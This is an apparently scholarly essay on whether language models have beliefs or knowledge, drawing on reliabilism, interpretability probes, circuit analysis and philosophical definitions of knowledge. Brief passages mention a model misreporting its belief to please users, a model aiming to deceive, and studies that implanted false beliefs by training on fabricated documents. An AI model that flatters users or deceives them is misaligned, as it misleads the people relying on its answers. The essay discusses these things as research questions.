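A neural network looks like an ideal case for this proposal because researchers can inspect every step. Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism of Max-of-K networks almost completely. The algorithm weights numbers by size and copies the result. An obvious parameter is the gap between the largest number and the next. Inputs with a large gap are almost always safe, and those with a gap of 1 are riskier.

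Process types are harder to identify in language models. Lyons wants the description of an algorithm to continue down to steps that the hardware performs directly. For a transformer, that would put nearly everything it does into one type, because it runs the same sequence of matrix operations whether it is naming a singer's mother or writing a limerick. A circuit is a more selective description, but researchers have to decide how much to leave out.

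The choice matters in arithmetic, where Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-8B combines many partial rules. If the algorithm is defined as "add up the support from all the rules that apply", every addition belongs to one type, which gives the right answer on about 97% of the sums they tested. If the definition includes the particular rules that applied, 42 + 212 shares its type with very few other sums. In the extreme case, each sum has its own type, and each type's success rate is again 0 or 100%.

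Pythia-6.9B appears to use the same kind of process but gets only 30% of additions right, so the difference must come from the process's parameters. One candidate is how strongly the rules support the right answer. But using this measure would build truth into the definition of the process, much like the type "based on adequate evidence". A better candidate is the gap between the highest-scoring answer and the next, whichever of them is right. Researchers could then measure how often the model is correct when the gap has a given size. That success rate would be informative because the definition doesn't guarantee that a large gap goes with a true answer.

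Recall raises a different difficulty because the same process can produce both truths and errors. Cheang and colleagues found one internal variable that could serve as a parameter, the size of the hidden states at the person's name. Compared with correct answers, it was about 5% smaller in layers 10 to 15 for unassociated hallucinations and about the same for associated hallucinations. Page views are a fact about Wikipedia, so they could not be a parameter on Lyons's definition, but they may reflect how strongly training established a name in the network.

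Lyons's method would therefore probably separate a correct answer about the singer from a guess about someone the model barely knows, but it might put the correct answer in the same type as an associated hallucination. That isn't an objection to the method, because reliabilists accept that a reliable process sometimes produces justified false beliefs. Whether the beliefs are justified depends on how often this type of recall is right.

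Researchers could measure the same internal variables for every answer, right or wrong, group the answers by those variables, and count the correct ones in each group. The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 suggests that some difference remains between correct answers and associated hallucinations. If that difference affects how the model processes queries in general, it could be another parameter for grouping answers, which would make the groups narrower.

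### Neurons or learned features

Describing a circuit also requires choosing its units. In 2023, Anthropic researchers argued on the Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore turned to learned features, such as those of the transcoders and sparse autoencoders described earlier.

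Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have reopened the question in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They report that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, and they use neurons directly to trace circuits.

This result is compatible with Anthropic's observation. A neuron could respond to a cat in one image and a car in another, while only a few neurons matter for either image. The neuron's contribution to a single episode may matter more for classifying that episode than everything the neuron can respond to.

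The choice of units affects the generality problem only if it changes which episodes count as the same type. A model might produce two answers using the same features but largely different neurons. A description based on features would then put the answers in one type, while a description based on neurons would separate them. If both descriptions produced the same groups, reliabilists could use either. A practical test would be to compare the groups, which would require labelled answers as well as circuits.

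Another risk with learned features is that the method used to find them can create structure of its own. Sparse autoencoders can score well on common summary measures even on a network with random weights, so those scores alone do not show that a feature corresponds to a step in a process the network has learned.

### Letting statistics choose the type

James Beebe proposed in 2004 that statistics could decide how finely to divide processes. As Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, explains, Beebe begins with processes that solve the same kind of problem by the same procedure on the same kind of system. A factor F is relevant if it changes the chance of getting a true belief:

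P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T)

The right type is the broadest one within which no factor changes the success rate. LLaMA-3-8B's success rate rises from 28.5% overall to 52% for the most viewed people, so popularity divides the type. The day of the week presumably makes no difference, so it doesn't create a new type.

Dutant and Olsson showed in 2013 that this rule leads to a trivial result. Of the 12,293 answers, 3,506 are true and 8,787 are false. If we group them by truth, no factor can change the success rate within either group, so every true answer comes from a perfectly reliable process and every false answer from a perfectly unreliable one.

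Banning any factor that mentions truth does not solve the problem, because other factors can serve as proxies for truth. If someone believes that there is a maple nearby, maple DNA in the area makes the belief much more likely to be true, but it has nothing to do with how the person formed the belief.

Kampa's repair allows a narrower type only if it differs in the problem it solves, the procedure it uses or the kind of system that runs it. This excludes irrelevant details, such as an inference being made at noon on January 1. It also seems to exclude good lighting, which clearly affects whether someone sees accurately. Kampa replies that the inputs partly define the problem, so seeing in good light can count as a different problem from seeing in poor light.

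For a network, this reply risks letting the trivial types back in, because someone could define a problem as exactly the 3,506 prompts that LLaMA-3-8B answers correctly. Kampa would exclude this by admitting only factors that are relevant to cognition. But the main difficulty is then deciding which factors those are, and for a network that depends on the same unfinished circuit analysis as Lyons's proposal.

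### The range over which reliability is measured

Even after we settle on a process type, its success rate depends on which cases we measure it on. In Robert Brandom's example, Henry looks at a real barn in a county full of barn facades, where his way of identifying barns is unreliable. If the rest of the state has only real barns, his method is reliable across the state. But if most other states are full of facades, it is unreliable across the country. Brandom concludes that objective probabilities cannot give a stable answer to whether Henry knows he is looking at a barn.

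Zalabardo (2017), in *Inferentialism and knowledge*, argues that this does not refute accounts that define truth-tracking by conditional probabilities. For a language model, though, someone still has to say which queries those probabilities cover and how common each kind is. Suppose a group of users asks 80% of its questions about people in the most viewed group and 20% about people in the least viewed. LLaMA-3-8B would be right in

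0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 5% = 42.6%

of cases. With the proportions reversed, the figure would be 14.4%, although nothing inside the model has changed.

Machine learning researchers face the same choice. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain that the standard theory defines a model's accuracy as the probability that it labels a randomly drawn case correctly. A test set gives a good estimate of this probability if its cases come from the same source as future ones and nobody used them to choose or adjust the model. If the 12,293 queries were a random sample of what users ask, the 28.5% would probably be within one percentage point of the true rate. But they are not, and a larger test of the same kind would only estimate the rate more precisely for the wrong set of questions.

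Accuracy can also fall when the world changes. As the COVID-19 virus mutated, some early symptoms became less reliable signs of infection. In other cases, a model has learned a shortcut that works only in the test data, such as using notes in the margins of medical scans to diagnose disease.

Grote and colleagues describe a proposal by Buijsman (2023), who uses learned systems to argue that justification requires reliability only over a local range of cases. Almost any image classifier is unreliable over the set of all possible images, most of which look like static. Yet a person can reasonably believe its output for a clear photograph of a dog. Buijsman therefore assesses reliability only over inputs similar to the actual one and beliefs with similar content.

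Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported in 2018 that gender classifiers could be about 99% accurate for light-skinned men but only about 65% accurate for dark-skinned women. An average over everyone would hide this difference. On Buijsman's view, a user may be justified in believing the output for a light-skinned man's face but not for a dark-skinned woman's.

The local range must be large enough to exclude lucky successes. A pupil who adds instead of multiplying will get 2 × 2 right, but not the neighbouring problem 2 × 3. Buijsman also requires that the success not be accidental, a condition met, for instance, if training adapted the system to cases of this kind.

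This favours the 52% over the 28.5% for the famous singer, but it doesn't settle which people or questions are similar enough. Similarity in fame, in wording and in hidden states could each give a different range of cases. Wording is a particularly poor guide, because a model can give the same answer to similarly worded prompts when it is true for only one of them. If a model links Obama strongly with Chicago, it may correctly complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" with "Chicago" and wrongly give the same answer when asked where he was born.

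### Grounds for trust outside the algorithm

Buijsman's cases concern a person who believes what a system outputs. Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, argues that such a person can be justified without anyone inspecting how the system works. The theory is called computational reliabilism, and it rests on indicators of reliability that fall into three groups:

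- the technical quality of the system, including how its developers collected data, wrote the code and maintained it
- its place in scientific practice, such as whether it implements accepted theories
- the debate through which scientific and public communities come to accept it or reject it

No single indicator guarantees that a system is reliable, and how much each indicator matters depends on what the system is used for. Repeated failures count against a system even if the other indicators are favorable.

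Durán's main example is a classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, 730 of which showed people convicted of crimes or wanted for them. The classifier achieved an AUROC of 0.954. To check that it had not memorised the photographs, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%.

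(Durán takes the 0.954 to mean that the classifier was right about 95% of the time, but an AUROC is not a rate of correct classification.)

Durán argues that if a system scores someone as a criminal from their facial features, neither the score nor a view of the functions that produced it would justify believing that the person is a criminal. The functions explain how the system reached its classification, but using them to justify it would be circular, and no accepted science supports inferring criminality from facial features.

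This overstates how much the example counts against inspection. If researchers found that the classifier relied on the style of the photographs, users would have a strong reason to distrust it. Durán acknowledges that a tool that identifies the relevant features could help people judge whether a system is scientifically sound. Inspection may therefore be more useful for detecting a bad process than for confirming that a process is good.

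Grote and colleagues worry, more generally, that expert knowledge and a good record are useful indicators only where people already agree on how to use a system and evaluate its results. Machine learning has itself disrupted these standards in medicine and criminal justice. Judges disagree, for example, about how far to rely on an algorithm's estimate of risk. Computational reliabilism may therefore presuppose the understanding of these systems that it is supposed to provide.

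External indicators also face the generality problem. A certificate that LLaMA-3-8B is reliable would have to specify the kinds of question it covers, and the table at the start of this section shows how much that matters.

### The user's process and the system's

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept much of computational reliabilism but think its account of the belief-forming process leaves out how a person interprets the computer's output. The resulting belief also depends on that interpretation, so reliability is a property of the person and the machine together.

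They illustrate this with KIARA, a project to develop a rescue robot for dangerous sites such as a suspected bomb laboratory. An inexperienced user who sees "door, 100%" on the robot's screen may conclude that there is certainly a door. Someone who knows how object recognition fails will be more cautious. The robot's radiation map works for radiation from solid objects, but a contaminated laboratory may contain other sources. A police officer who doesn't know this may wrongly conclude from the map that a room is safe.

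A user who believed every answer LLaMA-3-8B gave in the experiment would be right 28.5% of the time, while one who believed only its answers about the most viewed people would be right 52% of the time. The network's computation is the same for both users, but the second has a more reliable way of forming beliefs.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required success rate should rise with the harm an error would do. Someone may know that a bank opens on Saturday when a mistake would mean a small fine, but need to check the opening hours when a mistake would be disastrous. Similarly, a 52% success rate might be good enough for a guess in a quiz but not for settling an inheritance. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes can affect knowledge, but those who think they cannot may still accept that stakes affect which beliefs a person should act on.

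Few users can assess all this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Certifiers would need a "construction model" describing the system's main parts, how they interact, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. They would also examine how people use the system, including whether users are taught its limits. Certification would therefore still require some knowledge of the system's inner workings, though far less than a complete circuit would provide.

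The justification at issue is the user's, and it does not require the system to have beliefs. A person can be justified in trusting a thermometer, which has no beliefs. Schmidt and Blatt doubt that current language models have beliefs in the full sense.

If a network has beliefs, they could be better or worse justified than its user's. A careful user may reject most of the model's errors and so form beliefs that are more reliable than its answers, while a careless user may treat a tentative answer as certain and do worse than the model. A certificate or a user's caution cannot justify the network's own beliefs, because neither helps produce its answers. On a reliabilist view, that justification would have to come from the computation inside the network, and perhaps from the training that shaped it.

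## From a reliable signal to belief and knowledge

A good thermometer is right far more often than LLaMA-3-8B is about people's mothers, but nobody thinks the thermometer knows the room is warm. Reliabilists can explain this because their theory is about which beliefs are justified, and a thermometer has no beliefs. So a reliable signal inside a network isn't enough for knowledge unless the network also has something like a belief.

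A thermostat does a little more, because its reading switches the heating on and off. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal, although it may not have beliefs in the ordinary sense. A language model can do much more than a thermostat, but it isn't obvious which of its extra abilities matter for belief.

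### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating an internal state of a language model as a belief. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for reworded, negated and combined statements.
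- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to work out what to write.

A thermometer meets only the first condition. It cannot represent "It is below 20 degrees or the window is open", it covers only temperature, and its reading doesn't affect anything else it does.

The case for accuracy is that true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. But the test has to use suitable questions, just as someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language would start with whether it is raining, not with the speaker's views on monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein consider asking instead whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its training text. Reasonableness is much harder to test, but they allow that it may be the better standard for models trained on specially written text. For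 example, Slocum and colleagues trained models on false documents, and a probe that marks an implanted falsehood as true may be reading such a model's belief correctly.

### One probe against the four criteria

Bürger and colleagues' classifier for LLaMA3-8B is a useful test case because there is some evidence about it on every criterion. It does well on accuracy, scoring 94% on topics left out of training.

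Coherence is harder to meet. If a probe's scores are to behave like degrees of belief, they have to obey the laws of probability. For two statements A and B, this requires

P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

If a probe gives "Paris is in France" 0.9 and "Proust was French" 0.8, it has to give the combined statement between 0.7 and 0.8.

The classifier's accuracy on combined statements was only 75%, which implies that it contradicts itself fairly often. Suppose that it judges each half of a combined statement wrongly 6% of the time. Verdicts that followed logically from its verdicts on the halves would then be wrong at most 12% of the time, and right at least 88% of the time. Since the classifier was right only 75% of the time, it must have contradicted its own verdicts in at least 13% of cases. (This assumes that the halves were no harder to judge than the statements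 behind the 94%.)

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. The classifier works across topics and on role-played lies. But Poulis and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt can change the truth direction in a similar model, so a single direction may not work in every context.

Uniformity is also the most debatable criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for practical reasons, since people can't do much with a belief they don't know how to find. They accept that a model without a single belief-like representation might still track truth piecemeal, and so have beliefs in some sense. They also say that what counts as uniform depends on the available methods, so better tools could make a model meet the criterion without any change in the model. A standard for measuring beliefs can depend on our tools in this way, but it would be odd if what beliefs are did too.

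The classifier does fairly well on use, at least in a narrow setting. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted hidden states along Bürger and colleagues' direction, they changed which word the model favoured to complete a statement. A belief should also affect decisions about other things. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. An experimenter pushes the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the belief.

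This kind of test is hard to apply generally because a belief's effect depends on what the system is trying to do. A model that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs, but it uses them to write different things. So the classifier's signal is clearly more like a belief than a thermometer's reading, but no experiment has yet shown that it plays a belief's full role.

### Representation, action and belief

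The case that language models represent the world at all is stronger. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation, and argue that language models satisfy all of them:

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes can read it |
| The states affect behaviour | Changing them changes the output |
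| They support recognisable reasoning | Models handle new cases, not only memorised ones |
| Their structure mirrors what they represent | Colour terms have similar relations inside models to those people perceive |
| A selection process gave them their function | Training keeps weights that reduce errors |

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without including the board or the rules. Probes could still read from its hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the hidden states to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. When they left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four opening moves, the model played equally well from that opening.

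Othello is an unusually favourable case because the list of moves determines the board, whereas the sentence "Paris is in France" does not determine where Paris is. Later work also suggests that Othello-GPT produces its moves using many narrow rules, much as Llama3-8B does arithmetic. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge such findings but think the overall case for representation remains strong.

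They are much less sure about belief. Most theories connect beliefs with desires and actions. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain what it does. On this view, coding agents are a promising case. An agent can divide a task into parts, write code, run tests and change its plan when a test fails, and the natural explanation is that it wants the program to work and believes that part of it doesn't.

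Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution. An agent's goals come from the user, it usually starts each session without memories of earlier ones, and its behaviour may reflect competing influences from training and instructions. The first seems weak, since an employee who works towards an employer's goals still has beliefs. Saved notes can partly make up for missing memories. The third is more serious, because it raises the possibility that an agent has no consistent set of goals.

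Representationalists instead hold that a belief requires an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. Interpretability research is better suited to testing this view, because researchers can examine and change a network's states directly. But researchers still need an account of the causal role that distinguishes a belief from other representations.

### Believing, wanting and supposing

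Chalmers builds a research programme called propositional interpretability around this distinction. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Much interpretability research looks for concepts, but the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it. Researchers also need to identify the system's attitude to a complete proposition, since a system that expects a war differs greatly from one that wants a war.

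The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. An ideal log would also show which attitudes were reasons for others and which mechanisms produced them.

No current method comes close. Probes usually need separate training for each proposition, using examples where researchers already know the answer. One method that Chalmers describes partly avoids this by assembling propositions from their parts. It trains one probe to find people's names and another to find countries, then uses a third to match each name with its country, producing propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method still covers only a narrow range of facts, and probes in general do not obviously extend to goals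 or probabilities.

A truth probe also gives little evidence about which type of attitude a model has toward a sentence. Ying and colleagues found that probes transfer between facts and fiction, so a high score for "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" could reflect belief in the sentence, acceptance of it within a story or a temporary supposition.

An occurrent judgement is active at a particular time, whereas a dispositional belief persists even when the person isn't thinking about it, as a sleeping person still believes that Paris is in France. Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in a network's activity and dispositional ones in its weights. Truth probes read the activity produced by a particular sentence, so they give only indirect evidence about the model's dispositional beliefs.

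Chalmers avoids some disputes about minds by using broader notions, such as "goals" and "models", that also apply to thermostats. This makes the research easier to begin, but it doesn't settle whether a network knows anything. Showing that a network has beliefs only in the sense that a thermostat does is not enough to show that it has knowledge.

### Answers that change with the context

A language model might say in one conversation that cakes bake at 350°F and in another that they bake at 450°F. Goldstein and Levinstein regard such instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs, and they suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs and goals, or the model might have a stable belief that it sometimes misreports to please the user.

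Probes can help compare these replies, since a stable belief should leave a stable internal signal. The results so far are mixed. In Mallen and colleagues' models, the name Bob changed the answers, but a probe could still detect the right answer, which fits the second reply. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, a system prompt stating a false claim reversed both the model's answers and the probe's output. That fits the first reply better, although the model could also have been supposing the claim for the sake of the conversation. That would explain why it often gave up the claim when challenged.

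Chalmers suggests that a model plausibly has a false belief if it always gives the same wrong answer, but that if its answer depends on the wording of the question, it may be in what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". A person in this state has no definite belief but may have one relative to a context. A man who sincerely says that his neighbourhood is safe but never walks there at night might be an example. This seems a reasonable description of many of the unstable answers, but it also means that a single probe score can't show what a model believes.

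Grace Helton argues that a state a system cannot revise is not a belief, because people are obliged to revise their beliefs in response to strong evidence against them, and nobody can be obliged to do what they are unable to do. This looks like a problem for a trained model whose weights no longer change. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn from evidence within a conversation. On their account, a model's occurrent (currently active) states could count as beliefs under Helton's argument, while what is stored in its weights would not. That would be surprising for research on factual recall, which is mostly about the stored facts.

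### Definitions of knowledge and ways to test them

Even if a network has beliefs, philosophers disagree about what turns a belief into knowledge. The table pairs the five definitions in *Defining Knowledge*, by Fierro and colleagues, with the kind of internal evidence that would bear on each:

| What knowledge is | Relevant internal evidence |
|---|---|
| True belief, if belief requires more than an isolated guess | Probes that are accurate and coherent, with interventions to test for use |
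| Justified true belief | The reliability of the circuit behind an answer, or whether the model relied on good reasons |
| A basic mental state that has no analysis into belief plus other conditions | Very little |
| True belief that comes from intellectual virtue | Whether a stable ability, such as careful checking, produced the answer |
| Something that supports correct predictions | Whether changing the state damages predictions about related matters |

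Probes and interventions are most useful for the first and last definitions. Circuits matter more for justification and virtue, which depend on how a belief came about. For example, Lee and colleagues' number-puzzle model compared each result with the target before accepting it. This check contributes to the model's success, but it is too narrow to count as much of a virtue.

The third definition comes from Timothy Williamson, who holds that knowing is a state of mind a person can be in only if what they know is true. A model's hidden state alone therefore cannot show whether the model knows something. If Paris stopped being part of France, a model cut off from the news could no longer know that Paris is in France, although nothing inside the model would have changed.

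Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about which definitions of knowledge they preferred and whether language models can know anything. A survey can show that people use the word "knowledge" differently, but not whose definition is correct. Such differences are a good reason for researchers to say which definition they mean. Some researchers, for instance, require only that a model give the right answer when a question is reworded, which is far weaker than most of the definitions above.

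### Tacit knowledge as a common cause

Circuit analysis might be able to find a more modest kind of knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires more than behaviour that fits the rule, but the rule need not be explicitly stored. For example, if a network correctly tells cats from dogs, its behaviour might fit both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, and its answers alone may not show which rule guides it.

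Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, inputs with related meanings must lead to their outputs through a shared internal cause, and those inputs must have a common property that activates this cause. If a network has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a single mechanism should contribute to its completions of both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". A network that had memorised each sentence separately would not meet the conditions.

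Davies thought neural networks could not meet the third condition, because their internal pattern for a word changes with the context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding requires similarity instead of an identical property, arguing that language models represent related inputs as nearby lists of numbers, so the same mechanism can process those inputs.

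This change is reasonable, but similarity alone doesn't show that the mechanism is the same. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous landmarks and may have similar representations, yet the model has to connect them with different cities. Most of the support for a shared mechanism therefore has to come from interventions.

Budding relies on experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who altered weights in the middle layers of GPT-J so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to reworded prompts and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as expected if the edit had altered a shared cause of the model's answers. But later researchers found that edits in other places could work about as well, so the original method may not have found where the model stores the fact. Chalmers adds that the edit worked in only one direction, since the prompt "Rome has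 a tower called" still did not produce "the Eiffel Tower".

The account could make a claim about knowledge more precise, as in the case of the arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied in Llama3-8B. Switching off the neurons for a particular pattern did the most damage to the model's answers on sums that fit the pattern, which suggests that those answers share a cause. The model might therefore have tacit knowledge of many partial rules about remainders and ranges without tacit knowledge of a general procedure for addition.

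Tacit knowledge in this sense does not require truth. After the edit, a shared mechanism places the Eiffel Tower in Rome as systematically as the old one placed it in Paris. We can use Davies's conditions to determine how a network organises its answers, but we need a separate test for reliability. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge supports any stronger claim to knowledge.

### Animals, instruments and language models

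Nonhuman animals are a helpful comparison because many people credit them with knowledge even though animals can't define their terms or defend their conclusions. In 2024, Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul distinguished the instrumental knowledge that lets a language model perform tasks from worldly knowledge, which involves a model of how the world works. They suggested that a language model might acquire some worldly knowledge through instrumental knowledge.

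Critics object that in animal research, "instrumental knowledge" usually means an understanding of how actions lead to outcomes. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food shows this kind of knowledge if it presses less once the food has become unappealing. The critics think a language model is more like a map or an abacus, which people use to find things out but which has no knowledge of its own.

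The comparison with a map works best for a model trained only to predict existing text. A model trained by reinforcement learning learns from the results of its own outputs, and a coding agent can change its plan after a failed test. This removes one of the clearest differences between these systems and the rat, though it does not establish that either system knows anything.

### Does knowledge require reasons?

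A reliable process can seem insufficient for knowledge even in a person. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the president is in New York. Many people think Norman doesn't know this, because from his own point of view the belief is no better than a guess. A network that outputs a correct answer without access to any reason for it seems to be in the same position.

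Reliabilists can reply that small children and animals know things without being able to defend them. Ernest Sosa allows for both reactions by distinguishing animal knowledge, which requires a reliable ability, from reflective knowledge, which also requires some understanding of why the ability is reliable. If networks know anything, it is more plausible at present that they have animal knowledge. Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence tracks its commitment to an answer better than the answer's correctness, which is evidence that reflection in these systems is still weak.

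Reflection may also not have to happen within one person. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) combines the demand for accessible reasons with the demand for reliability, and treats justification as distributed across groups of people. A scientist can rely on a colleague's measurement without being able to defend every step. This helps explain how a person could gain knowledge by using a language model within a well-run institution, but it doesn't follow that the model has that knowledge.

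### Does knowledge require experience?

Someone might instead deny that a system without conscious experience can know anything. *Can AI Know?* (2024) points out that the traditional definition of knowledge requires only a justified true belief that isn't true by luck of the kind Gettier described. It doesn't mention experience, so anyone who wants to rule out knowledge in an AI system without experience has to change the definition.

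The argument does not show that any existing system meets the definition. A critic can also accept the definition but say that belief, or understanding what a sentence means, requires experience. The disagreement is then about the theory of belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria do not include experience either. The critic would have to explain what a state that met all four would still lack.

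Another worry is that a model trained only on text, without sensory experience, has no contact with the things the text describes. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that contact can be indirect, since cats cause people to write about cats and that text affects the model. Similarly, a barometer can represent a coming storm without the storm causing its reading, because falling air pressure causes both. Many current models also process images, so a lack of sensory input is not a limitation of the whole technology.

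### Does a model only pass on what others know?

If a model's signal comes from its training text, perhaps the writers have all the knowledge and the model only transmits it, as a library does. Reynolds's account of inherited dependence on the facts gives this view some support.

Getting information from others doesn't by itself rule out knowledge, since most people know where Paris is only because others told them. But the receiver must assess that information well enough. People can often notice that a source is unreliable, whereas a library stores true and false books in the same way. Slocum and colleagues' models usually absorbed false claims even when each document carried a warning, which makes them look more like the library. Their resistance to egregious claims is slight evidence against this.

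The objection is also much weaker for answers that the training data did not contain. The Max-of-K networks, for example, were right on nearly all inputs after training on only a small fraction of them. People designed the task and supplied the correct answers for training, but not the answers to new inputs, so the knowledge in the training data cannot fully explain the network's success on those inputs.

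Who gains knowledge may depend on how people use the system. The programme for UC Irvine's *Knowledge Technology and Society* (2026) includes a talk in which the philosopher John Greco develops several models of how people come to know things from generative AI. In these models, the AI is an external instrument, an artificial agent, part of an extended agent or part of a group agent. A user can gain knowledge from an instrument that has none, but if the AI is an agent, it becomes a possible source of testimony, and whether it knows anything itself matters much more.

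### Definition first, or discovery first

These disagreements stem from a dispute about method. Some philosophers think that we have to settle what knowledge is before we can look for it in experiments. A researcher who finds a direction in a network's hidden states and calls it "knowledge" may have found familiarity or confidence instead. Without some idea of how knowledge differs from these, the researcher can't discover the mistake by collecting more data about the same direction. Gettier used analysis alone to show that a justified true belief is not always knowledge, and he could not have learned this by measuring the brain of Smith, the believer in his cases.

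The opposing view treats knowledge as something in the world that people can recognise before they can define it, just as they once identified water by its look and taste. Chemists later discovered what water was made of and found that some clear liquids were not water. W. V. Quine proposed in 1969 making epistemology part of the scientific study of how people get from sensory input to theories, an approach known as naturalised epistemology. Hilary Kornblith later argued that knowledge is a natural phenomenon that biologists already rely on to explain how animals succeed in their environments. On this view, discoveries about animals or machines could show that our present concept of knowledge groups things badly.

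Paul Churchland went further by separating reliabilism from propositions. He argued that most of what a brain has learned is more like a set of maps than a list of sentences. Maps can be more or less accurate rather than simply true or false, and a reliabilist could ask whether a learning process tends to produce accurate ones. Some internal states of networks seem to fit this description. For example, each of Llama3-8B's arithmetic neurons contributes to an answer without representing a complete statement that could be true or false. A truth probe would be the wrong tool for studying such a neuron. It would be better to measure how closely the neuron's activity follows the numerical pattern it responds to.

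Chalmers takes a position between these views. He thinks terms like "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI systems, and researchers may have to replace them with more precise ones. But he thinks explanations in terms of goals and representations will probably remain useful, because a full list of a network's calculations would be hard for people to follow and wouldn't show general patterns.

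Researchers already revise their concepts. Budding weakened one of Davies's conditions to suit the design of language models, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect their idea of uniformity to change as methods improve. The danger is that researchers will respond to each failed test by weakening the definition until the network passes. One safeguard is to apply every new definition to simple cases as well. If a revised definition of knowledge also covers a thermometer, it no longer captures the difference that the research was meant to explain.
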